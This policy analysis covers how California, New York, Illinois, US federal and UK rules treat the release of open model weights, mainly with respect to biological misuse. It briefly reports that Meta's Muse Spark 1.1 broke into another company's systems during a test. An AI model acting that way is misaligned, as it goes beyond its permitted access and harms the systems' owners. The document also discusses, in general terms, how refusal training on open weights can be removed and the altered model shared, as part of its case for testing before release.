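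None of the texts exempts a model because its weights are public or its licence is free. California's law mentions the open-source community only as a group to consult when the state reviews its definitions. *SB 53 FAQs*, written about an earlier draft, said that the transparency and reporting rules would apply whether or not a large developer open-sourced its models. New York exempts universities in the state for academic research on AI, whatever licence they use.

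Lawmakers allowed for open release in one framework duty. Large developers must describe how they secure "unreleased" weights against theft or alteration, so the duty ends when they publish the weights.

### What a developer has to do before a release

If a company with $1 billion in annual revenue wants to publish the weights of a model it trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, it must have a public framework that describes how it tests for catastrophic capabilities, reduces the risk, uses outside assessors and decides whether to deploy. By the day of release, it must also publish a transparency report that summarizes its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

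The state does not approve these documents, and the developer can publish the report at the same time as the weights. In that case, an official alarmed by the biological assessment would be too late to prevent copying. The developer may also redact details to protect public safety, which is sensible for biology but makes the assessment harder for outsiders to check.

These laws still require more than some developers have done voluntarily. Özcan and colleagues point out that Meta released its most advanced open-weight models in 2025 without publishing any assessment against its own safety framework. The laws would prohibit a large developer from doing that with a frontier model.

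A framework has to explain the developer's approach, but the laws set no minimum standard for it. A company could write that refusal training is an adequate safeguard for open weights, even though users can easily remove it. But a company must follow its published framework or risk a penalty. If the framework rules out publishing the weights of a model above some level of biological capability, publishing them anyway would break the law. This is the closest the three laws come to a biological limit on release, but each company chooses its own limit and can loosen it later, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

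Starting in 2028, Illinois will require an auditor with no financial ties to the company to review unredacted documents and report on whether the company has substantially complied. The company must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. If a framework promised a test like OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss, the auditor could check that the company had carried it out, but would not decide whether the release was safe.

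New York and Illinois also bar large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, although the state agency can ask for more. Neither law lets the agency reject a statement because the model is dangerous. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid fees.

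### The ban that New York removed

The RAISE Act that the New York legislature passed in June 2025 was much stricter. The *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025) barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It defined critical harm as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or through certain autonomous crimes. Its definition of deployment covered making a model available for others to modify and copy, so it included releasing open weights.

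The attorney general could have asked a court for an order against the developer and for penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The law required the developer to send the state its safety protocol before deployment, and the protocol had to describe how the company tested whether someone could modify the model to make it riskier. The state would therefore have had some warning and a legal basis for stopping the publication of dangerous weights. But the law did not define "unreasonable" or impose a waiting period, so the attorney general would have had to act quickly and persuade a judge with evidence produced mostly by the developer.

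*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised this approach because it would provide recourse against companies that failed to protect the public. According to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*, the AI Alliance, an industry group, objected that developers cannot foresee every harm and that the law would curb open-source development. The group also expected companies to stop offering advanced models in New York. A company can stop offering a hosted model in one state, but a developer that publishes weights cannot keep copies out of that state.

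S. 8828 repealed the whole article, including the ban, and replaced it with one modelled on California's law. The repeal also removed the duty to implement appropriate safeguards and the attorney general's power to seek a court order under the act. The old article was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, 90 days after it became law, and Hochul signed the replacement on 27 March, so the ban may have been in force for about a week.

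The amendment also removed a clause that covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million of compute. None of the three current laws has such a clause. A developer can therefore probably publish a distilled model that inherits much of a frontier model's biological knowledge without triggering the duties, as long as the smaller model's own training stays below 10^26 operations.

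### Incidents involving other people's copies

Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents involving their own frontier models. One type is theft of the weights, or unauthorised access to them or modification of them, that leads to death or injury. This category hardly fits a model whose licence lets anyone download and alter it, because most modifications are authorised, but it might apply if the licence prohibited removing safeguards.

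Another type is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. This would cover a biological attack with the original model if the developer's decision to publish the model materially contributed to it. It is less clear whether the developer must report an attack that used a derivative model, because the law refers to "its frontier models" and a version that someone else altered and republished may no longer be the developer's.

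Hochul's signing memo, reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), allows a developer that reports an incident involving a model modified by an unaffiliated third party to describe the limits of its knowledge. This suggests she expected that developers would sometimes have to report incidents involving derivatives. But the wording does not appear in S. 8828, so a court might give it little weight.

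The reporting deadlines also depend on what the developer knows. California allows 15 days after the developer discovers an incident, and New York and Illinois allow 72 hours after it has reason to believe one has occurred. A developer of open weights would usually learn about misuse from the police, researchers or the news, so its report would give the state little new information.

A person who alters a published model usually has no duties under these laws. In California and New York, a frontier developer is someone who has personally used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train the model. Removing refusals or restoring excluded knowledge takes a tiny fraction of that. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) adds that companies that only use, host, license or build on other people's models are not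 frontier developers. One loosely drafted clause in New York and Illinois sets a $1,000 daily penalty for "any person" who operates a large frontier model without a filed statement. It could be read to cover anyone who runs a downloaded copy, but it probably covers only large frontier developers, since only they have to file.

Under the original RAISE Act, harm caused by another person counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence, and reasonable design or security measures could have prevented the harm. Misuse of open weights nearly always involves another person, so this test would often have determined whether the harm counted. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that the amended act dropped this test. A New York developer can still argue that someone else was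 responsible.

### Information that is already public

The laws exclude risks from information that a model outputs if people can find it "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose model). The ability to repeat a textbook therefore does not make a model a catastrophic risk under these laws. This is a form of the marginal-risk argument, but with a stricter baseline than the one OpenAI used for gpt-oss, because a developer cannot point to a rival's model that already gives the same dangerous answer. Each new release is compared with websites, books and papers, so earlier open models do not raise the baseline.

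The exclusion covers only information. A model that finds the mistake in a user's failed experiment may draw entirely on published facts, but its advice on that experiment might not appear in any public source. An agent that runs biological design software also does more than supply information. Another exclusion covers harm from a model combined with other software, but only if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A developer whose language model helped a novice operate a separate protein-design tool could not rely on this exclusion if that help contributed materially to the harm.

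### Which open-weight developers meet the thresholds

Meta, Google, Alibaba and OpenAI all have annual revenue far above the $500 million threshold. DeepSeek is privately owned and does not publish its accounts, so outsiders cannot readily tell whether it exceeds the threshold.

The compute threshold of 10^26 operations excludes many more models. Under the rule of six operations per weight per word fragment, a model with 200 billion weights would have to train on more than 83 trillion fragments to pass it. Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25 operations, or a little over a third of the threshold, for Llama 3.1 405B, its largest open model of 2024. DeepSeek trained V3, the basis for R1, on 14.8 trillion fragments. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion of them for each fragment, so its training took an estimated 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. OpenAI's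 model card for gpt-oss-120b lists 2.1 million hours of training on Nvidia H100 chips. Even if the chips ran at their full speed of about 2 × 10^15 operations a second throughout, the total would be roughly 1.5 × 10^25.

The strongest open models of 2026 may have used much more computing power, and the laws also count what the developer later uses for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Biological models are far below the threshold. The largest biological training runs recorded by Epoch AI used about a hundredth of it, and a protein model might not be general enough to qualify anyway.

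A law can also cover a company but not its open model. In 2025, supporters of SB 53 said OpenAI was one of only two companies that met an earlier draft's thresholds, because of its large hosted models. The framework and transparency report requirements apply only to a company's frontier models, so publishing gpt-oss would not trigger them. But California's whistleblower rules cover foundation models of any size. A safety employee at OpenAI who believed that a smaller open model posed a specific and substantial danger could report it to the attorney general, and OpenAI could not lawfully retaliate. New York's final act has no whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

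A startup that trained an open model above 10^26 operations but earned less than $500 million would have lighter duties than a larger developer. Its transparency report would have to give the release date, languages, intended uses and similar details, but need not assess biological risk. It would also have to report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. However, the main penalty clauses in all three laws apply only to large frontier developers, so a state could not use them to fine the startup for ignoring these duties.

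California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might pose significant catastrophic risk in future and require another law. Most open models currently fall into at least one of these groups. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after, but any new duties would lapse wherever federal law overrides them.

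## What has the US federal government decided about open models?

No US federal rule stops a developer from publishing a model's weights because of biological risk. The government chose in 2024 to monitor open models and in 2025 to encourage them. In August 2026, officials left open models out of a voluntary pre-release review, which tests advanced models for hacking ability but not for biology. A White House agreement signed that September mentions biosecurity, but it is voluntary and only six companies signed it.

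### Monitoring, then encouragement

President Biden's 2023 order on AI also asked the Commerce Department to study models whose weights anyone can download. The department gave the task to NTIA, its telecommunications agency, which reported in July 2024. NTIA weighed three policies: restricting publication, monitoring open models and preparing to act, or accepting and promoting openness. Restriction could have meant banning wide distribution, requiring a licence, or requiring a staged release. In its main biological example, NTIA said that limiting access to certain models trained on biological data might make weapons harder to design and produce.

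Some groups also told NTIA that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers the publication of weights, as some courts have held for software code. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has argued that the First Amendment gives no general right to publish weights. NTIA concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions and recommended monitoring. But if officials discover that a published model is dangerous, they can act only against later releases.

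The Trump administration went further towards openness in *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025. The plan left the choice between open and closed release to developers and told agencies to support open models. It also called for government evaluation of frontier models for national security risks, including biological ones, and for stricter screening of DNA orders placed by federally funded researchers. But it did not specify what should happen if an evaluation found that an open model was dangerous. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel note that the US government sees advanced open models as geostrategically valuable, and argue that governments have left the risks largely unaddressed.

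### The voluntary review of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed the order that created the review. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross it and become "covered frontier models".

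A developer can ask whether a model in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and help officials choose those partners. The aim is to let organisations such as hospitals, banks and utilities fix weaknesses in their software before attackers can use the model to find them.

The order does not mention biology. A model with exceptional knowledge of virology but ordinary hacking skills would not be covered. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) notes that developers may also be unable to tell in advance whether a model is covered, because the test is classified. Under the order, nothing in the section on the review authorises officials to require a licence for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of models, so they can't use that section to make a developer wait before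 uploading weights.

### Talk of banning Chinese models

The argument over open models intensified in July, when the Chinese company Moonshot introduced Kimi K3. ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), citing Axios, reports that officials were considering procurement limits and cybersecurity warnings to discourage American companies from using Chinese models. The year before, the Commerce Department had also examined adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which would have barred Americans from accessing their technology without a licence. Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July, a week after that report. Feng's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (2026) reports that K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, more than any earlier open model.

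Biological risk is only one of several concerns in this debate, and the measures that officials have discussed mostly address the others.

| Concern | Measure | Likely effect on biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese developers copy American models through distillation | Sanctions or the Entity List | Indirect; might slow later open models |
| American companies come to depend on cheap Chinese models | Disclosure of use, procurement limits | Almost none |
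| Chinese models expose data or write insecure code | Cybersecurity warnings | Almost none |
| A model helps someone make a weapon | Testing before release | Direct, if a failed test can stop publication |

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the government could sanction Chinese companies found to have stolen intellectual property through distillation. In November, Reuters reported a milder plan to make companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. NDTV's *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use*, which carries the report, gives the example of Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. It was unclear whether the plan had much support, and officials had not yet imposed any restriction or punishment. Two Republican committee chairs in the House of Representatives were also investigating American companies'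 use of Chinese models. Reuters describes concerns about dependence on China and stolen technology. The disclosure plan would not stop a person who wants a weapon from downloading Qwen.

Export controls restrict who may receive something, so they fit poorly with published weights, which anyone can download. The Biden administration's export rule of January 2025 controlled some closed weights but excluded published ones, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains, and the Trump administration announced that May that it would rescind the rule. An essay on the law and security site Just Security argues that applying export controls to open models would end open access by forcing developers to check every user's identity, while doing little about misuse inside the United States. The controls can work on hosted models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam,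 2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide, which it could not have done if it had published the weights. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) argues that export rules meant to prevent the spread of biological weapons may be increasing the risk.

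### The industry letter and Amodei's reply

Companies that feared restrictions responded on 24 July with a public letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). Willison counted 235 signatories by early August (*Open letters about AI development*, 2026). Google and OpenAI signed after the launch, although both sell mostly closed models (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026).

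The signatories make an economic argument that a company or university can adapt an open model without training its own, paying a frontier developer for every task, or being tied to a provider that might raise prices. They also make a security argument. Attackers can breach or misuse closed models too, and when there are only a few closed providers, the failure of one would affect everyone. Many independent researchers can examine an open model and find its weaknesses, and defenders need tools as capable as the attackers'. The signatories accept that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms".

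They also warn that early restrictions could drive innovation overseas. According to an article in Just Security, most governments, universities and start-ups can't afford to build a frontier model and will use whatever open models exist, so ending American releases would move them to Chinese ones. This also matters for biology, because in SecureBio's test gpt-oss-120b refused far more risky questions than DeepSeek-V3.1 did. A ban that reached only American developers could therefore leave casual users with more permissive models.

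The security argument is weaker for biology, which the letter never mentions. Its example is cybersecurity, where a defender can use a model to find a flaw and repair it. In a post published by Anthropic, Dario Amodei replied that biology may favour attackers much more. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while vaccines and other defences take years to deploy even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American COVID-19 vaccine programme. He wants testing before release to determine whether open models help attackers or defenders more.

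Amodei denied that Anthropic had ever sought a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not hinder attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Instead, he proposed tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks. Less capable models from start-ups and universities would be exempt. He accepted that testing would have to be global to work, and thought China might agree to limited cooperation on biological weapons because it would also be a target. He did not say in the post what should happen to an open model that fails.

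### Why the review left open models out

On 4 August, the White House showed companies the framework for the June review. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either criterion. It excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts them once released. During the 30 days, the developer has to keep the model in a high-security environment, log everyone who uses it and limit its own employees' access. Several officials would share the review, and officials asked companies to submit models close to their final form.

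The White House did not publish the framework, which was still secret in September according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, told the Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the test, but none to hide how the programme works. The secrecy makes it hard to know whether the exclusion has limits. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), citing American press reports, says that an exempt open model might face review later if its abilities jumped. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told companies at the briefing that they were considering extending the framework to open models. They do not appear to have done so by early December.

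Exclusion has some drawbacks for open developers. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that some feared customers would prefer closed models that the government had reviewed. Companies working with open weights also didn't know whether they could submit a model voluntarily. Stan (2026) describes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* a coalition from the left and right that wanted the framework published, and notes that the preview largely left out open-source developers.

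### MacCarthy's case for a single review

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that publishing weights is a business choice that shouldn't change the safety review. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 broke into another company's systems during a test, and Meta planned to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. Under the framework, the planned release would exempt Muse Spark 1.2, although it could misbehave in the same way. MacCarthy agrees with the industry letter that a general ban on open models would be a terrible idea, but he wants the government to prohibit any model, open or closed, that fails its assessment.

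One objection is that a review achieves nothing if users can remove an open model's safeguards afterwards. MacCarthy answers that fine-tuning and distillation can also defeat the safeguards of closed models. This is true but only a partial answer, because a provider that offers fine-tuning on its own servers can inspect the training data and close a user's account. A better answer is that reviewers can measure what a model can do with its refusals removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, so removing them later would not invalidate the result.

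Opponents also say a ban would be unenforceable once the weights are public. MacCarthy replies that governments ban guns and pirated films without stopping every offender, and that American law can reach the platforms and cloud companies that most people use to get or run a model. Controlling copies abroad would require cooperation from other governments, especially China's. He thinks the United States would have more leverage in those talks if every model had to pass the same review to enter its market, and that exempting open models gives up that leverage.

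His examples mostly involve hacking, but the argument is stronger for biology. A review before publication is the last chance to stop a dangerous open model, so the exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds. The exemption is easier to defend as a way to protect smaller developers, although a capability threshold like Amodei's would protect them without exempting Meta. MacCarthy's proposal would still need a biology test, because the June order would check an open model only for hacking ability.

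### Congress and the state laws

The administration has also tried to limit the state laws that do apply to published weights. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a White House fact sheet, calls the set of state rules inconsistent and costly. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the administration proposed a national framework for legislation in March 2026. The law firm Pillsbury reports that a bipartisan draft in June would have overridden some state AI laws for a limited time, and that the Justice Department had joined a lawsuit against Colorado's AI law.

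The effect of any override on open models would depend heavily on its wording. If Congress overrode the laws in California, New York and Illinois and left only the June review, no American rule would require a developer to assess an open model for biological risk.

Some bills in Congress would do more. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to join a Department of Energy testing programme before deployment. Its definition of deployment seems broad enough to include publishing weights. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act of 2026 would move oversight of advanced models to a civilian-led federal framework. Its co-sponsor Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, told Fortune that the work should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus".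 Neither bill appears to have passed by early December, and both will lapse if they do not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

Think tanks have proposed incentives instead of compulsory tests. AI companies want an antitrust exemption so that they can cooperate on security. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes granting one to laboratories that commit to publishing capable open models on a regular schedule, after each passes an independent risk evaluation. This would give companies a reason to accept testing, but it would also press them to keep releasing models. The evaluator's independence would be very important, because a biological test that delayed a promised release would hurt the developer.

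### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document that commits the companies to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threat controls during training and deployment. An internal team and an independent outside auditor each check the controls, and a committee of the company's board reviews the results and ensures that problems are fixed. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism and does not appear to apply to the wider industry.

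Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI all publish open models, so the accord could affect some releases that the June review exempts. The most useful controls for an open model apply before publication. The company could test for biological ability during training, and the board committee could refuse to release the weights. Reflection AI, an American start-up that publishes open weights, has not signed the accord, and neither have the Chinese developers.

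Administration officials met the six companies on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each agreed to form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. The only specific example the White House statement gives of what the controls should prevent is models gaining unexpected access to computer systems. The statement sets no biological standard for when a company should keep its weights private.

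Federal policy on biology has moved further on DNA orders. In *AI #196*, Zvi Mowshowitz noted in late November that the US now had a national policy on screening DNA orders. The government's new Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates AI policy between agencies, is considering how existing liability laws apply to AI companies. The force's report is due around the beginning of February 2027.

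## What does the United Kingdom ask of open-weight developers?

No UK statute governs the release of model weights. Ministers rely on voluntary commitments, published guidance and the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models but cannot compel developers to act. The government expects developers to decide in advance what level of risk is unacceptable, test their safeguards and withhold a model if the risk remains too high. In autumn 2026, two parliamentary committees called for legislation, but ministers do not appear to have introduced a bill on advanced models by early December.

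### The missing bill

Labour won the July 2024 general election on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the few companies building the most powerful models, but the government has not yet proposed them. Narayan's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a written answer to Parliament by the AI minister, gives the government's view that regulators should deal with the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use. Under that approach, a medical regulator might oversee a diagnostic tool and a financial regulator a lending model, but no regulator oversees a private individual who runs a downloaded model at home.

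In July 2026, a minister answered a House of Lords question about AI legislation by pointing to the AI Security Institute and a planned "regulation for growth Bill" (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September listed no bill on frontier AI. A day later, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that ministers would not support Labour MP Alex Sobel's bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI, though they were exploring narrower measures on national security.

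Sobel also chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a group of MPs and peers that called on 14 September for an AI bill and a single regulator. The committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* explains that British regulators cannot test AI systems before release or prevent a release that poses unacceptable risks. Developers deal with the AI Security Institute voluntarily. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, report that the committee's proposed regulator could test new systems before they reach the market and withdraw risky ones.

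In October, Narayan told developers more bluntly that "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." Developers who ignore this advice face no penalty. The new measures in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) mainly concern cyber defence. They include possible changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to bring serious AI incidents and near misses to light. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, which covers Prime Minister Andy Burnham's remarks on AI at the end of November, names no other bill. The bill tightens security rules for services such as hospitals and energy suppliers, and does not appear to cover the publication of weights.

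On 18 November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in the UK's safeguards in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), including the lack of stronger protection for "irreversible release". The report cites a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service, about rogue actors' interest in using AI for biological weapons. Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that the committee wants a new regulator, separate from the Institute, with power to delay or prohibit deployment. If Parliament agreed and counted uploading a model's weights as deployment, officials could for the first time stop a developer from publishing a biologically capable model.

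The Biological Weapons Act 1974 makes it an offence to develop, produce or acquire a biological weapon, whatever software the offender used. Officials have no obvious way to use the Act to stop a company from publishing a model for ordinary purposes.

### What developers promised at Seoul

In 2023, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* advised developers to set risk thresholds in advance, commit to safeguards at each one, and be prepared to pause if those safeguards were not in place. Signatories to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, publicly promised to follow much of this advice.

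Each signatory agreed to assess severe risks before deployment, define the level at which a risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, and explain how it would keep risks below that level. It promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep them below it. Each company sets its own threshold, and the text mentions no particular weapon. A separate statement at Seoul, from 27 countries and the EU, listed help with biological weapons as an example of a severe risk.

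The commitments do not appear to define deployment, but publishing weights is hard to exclude from the term, since it makes a model available to more people and with fewer controls than a hosted service does. The commitments also include securing "unreleased" weights, so the drafters evidently expected some signatories to release theirs.

Suppose a signatory decides that giving novices meaningful help with a biological weapon is an intolerable risk, and its new model can give that help. Filters and account checks might keep the risk of a hosted version below the threshold, but they would not work on a downloaded copy. The company could therefore sell access to the model but would have to keep the weights private. A company that set its threshold at help for trained experts might be able to publish the same model's weights without breaking its promise.

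Sixteen companies signed at first and four joined later. Many of them publish open weights, including Meta, Mistral AI, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI, NVIDIA, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, which have produced several of the strongest open models, have not signed.

Nobody can enforce the commitments in court. Signatories agreed to be open about how they carry them out, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets. Meta did not disclose this for its most advanced open models of 2025. Signatories that sell models in the EU now have stronger reasons to follow similar practices, because the Commission can fine them.

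### The Institute's advice on safeguards

The AI Security Institute does not oppose open release. In a post on managing open-weight risk, it calls open models "the lifeblood of open research and innovation in AI" and credits them with greater transparency and less concentrated markets. It also warns that their spread is irreversible and their safeguards can be removed. The Institute took part in the Deep Ignorance study of data exclusion.

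The UK's most practical advice covers misuse safeguards in general. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* introduces a paper, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, which sets out five principles that a developer can follow in order as a plan. The steps are the same for any model, but publishing the weights changes what a developer has to do at each one.

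| Step | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| State what the safeguards must achieve | Name the misuse, the likely attackers and the effort the safeguards should withstand | Assume that attackers can alter the weights |
| Plan the safeguards | Refusals, filters, account checks and monitoring | Refusals and data exclusion |
| Collect evidence that they work | Testers try to get past the live service | Testers also retrain the model and supply missing documents |
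| Plan checks after deployment | Repeat the tests and repair weaknesses | Repeat the tests, but nobody can repair existing copies |
| Justify the decision | Argue that the evidence and later checks are enough | Argue that the evidence is enough without later repairs |

The fourth step causes the most trouble. A company that hosts its model can accept some uncertainty at launch because it can respond to what it learns later, but an open-weight developer has to resolve it before uploading the weights. This is a reason to require stronger evidence from open-weight developers.

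The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* also gives an example of how to turn test results into a decision. A hypothetical developer measures how much effort testers need to get past its safeguards, then estimates how far that effort would discourage real attackers. The calculation is very different for published weights. If defeating the safeguards takes 200 hours, each of 50 people attacking a hosted model might have to spend that time while the provider looks for them. With an open model, one person can spend 200 hours and publish the altered version for the other 49 to download.

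Researchers from the Institute also helped write the review by Casper and colleagues, which lists 16 unsolved technical problems in managing open-weight risk, from choosing training data to tracking what happens to a model after release. The Institute does not appear to have published a rule for when a developer should keep weights private, so developers who follow all its advice still have to make that decision themselves.

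### How the Institute tests open models

The Institute needs a developer's cooperation to test a model before release. Once the weights are public, it can download them, run the model without its safeguards and take as long as it likes. It therefore gets its best access too late for its findings to prevent release. The results can still help hospitals, companies and other governments prepare, and they show what the next open model can probably do.

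The Institute's public work on open models has concentrated on hacking. In June 2026, Andrew Strait, a senior official there, said that open models might be only five to seven months behind the leading systems (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*). In July, the Institute published a fuller analysis, for which it tested models on specific cyber tasks and attacks on simulated networks to see which older closed models the open ones could match. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were among the open models that matched older closed systems, at much lower cost.

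A shorter lag leaves defenders less time. If a closed model gained a new hacking skill in January, defenders could once expect an open model to match it between July and November, but the newer estimate is between May and August.

The Institute warned against extending the cyber result to other fields. A program can check within seconds whether a hacking attempt worked, so developers can train and test models on huge numbers of such tasks. Checking advice about a laboratory procedure can take weeks and requires people and materials. Developers may also remove hazardous biology from training data, but few would remove computer code. These differences suggest open models could lag further behind in biology, though the partial evidence from RAND and SaferAI points to a gap of only months there too.

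The government has begun to spend more on AI biosecurity. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced £165 million for a National AI Biosecurity Initiative, and Narayan said that a new AI Biosecurity Lab would help protect people from emerging biological threats. The money could pay for the measurements that are now missing, but it places no duty on anyone who publishes a model.

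### Screening orders for DNA and RNA

The UK's most concrete biological safeguard is its screening guidance for synthetic DNA and RNA, which does not mention model weights. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published it in October 2024 for companies that make these materials and laboratories that buy them. Under the guidance, suppliers should check both the customer and the sequence, look into any concern before filling the order, and report suspicious requests. Customers should buy from suppliers that follow the guidance.

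Like other screening of DNA orders, these checks work whatever model the customer used. If a sequence check misses a disguised threat, checking the customer may still reveal that they have no laboratory or no plausible reason for the order.

The guidance is voluntary, and no UK law appears to have made it compulsory since. A supplier that follows it therefore bears costs that competitors can avoid, and a buyer turned away by one company can try another. A law would be more practical here than for model weights, because suppliers with premises in Britain would have to obey it and they ship a physical product that inspectors can trace. Buyers could still order from suppliers abroad unless the law also covered imports.

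### Advice or law

Supporters of the present approach argue that regulators who know a sector can judge AI's risks there better than a new central body. Lord Harper, a Conservative peer, defended this view in June, saying he wants existing regulators to apply common principles while weighing their duties to support growth and innovation (Hansard, 2026). Ludlam and colleagues add that a single regulator may lack specialist knowledge, and that AI products are hard to regulate because developers keep updating them.

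These arguments apply better to products than to published weights. A medical regulator can inspect a hospital's chatbot, but no sector regulator is responsible for an upload that anyone can use for any purpose. Constant updates are also less of an obstacle, because a published file does not change after release.

Uncertainty about the science is a stronger reason to prefer advice to law. In the House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety*, Rough (2026) notes continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how to reduce them. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds no agreed way to judge whether a developer's biological safeguards work or how they should be strengthened as models improve. A statute that set a pass mark now could lock a poor test into law, while the Institute can revise guidance in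 weeks. Companies might also share less with the Institute if it could punish them, although the Society for Computers & Law reports that the Commons committee would avoid this by giving enforcement to a separate regulator.

Britain's limited reach is the most serious practical objection to a law. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledges that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models, open and closed, outside the UK's jurisdiction. If Parliament banned a model's release and the developer published the model abroad, people in Britain could still download it. Narayan (2026) said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that openly distributed models "make it impossible to be an isolated island".

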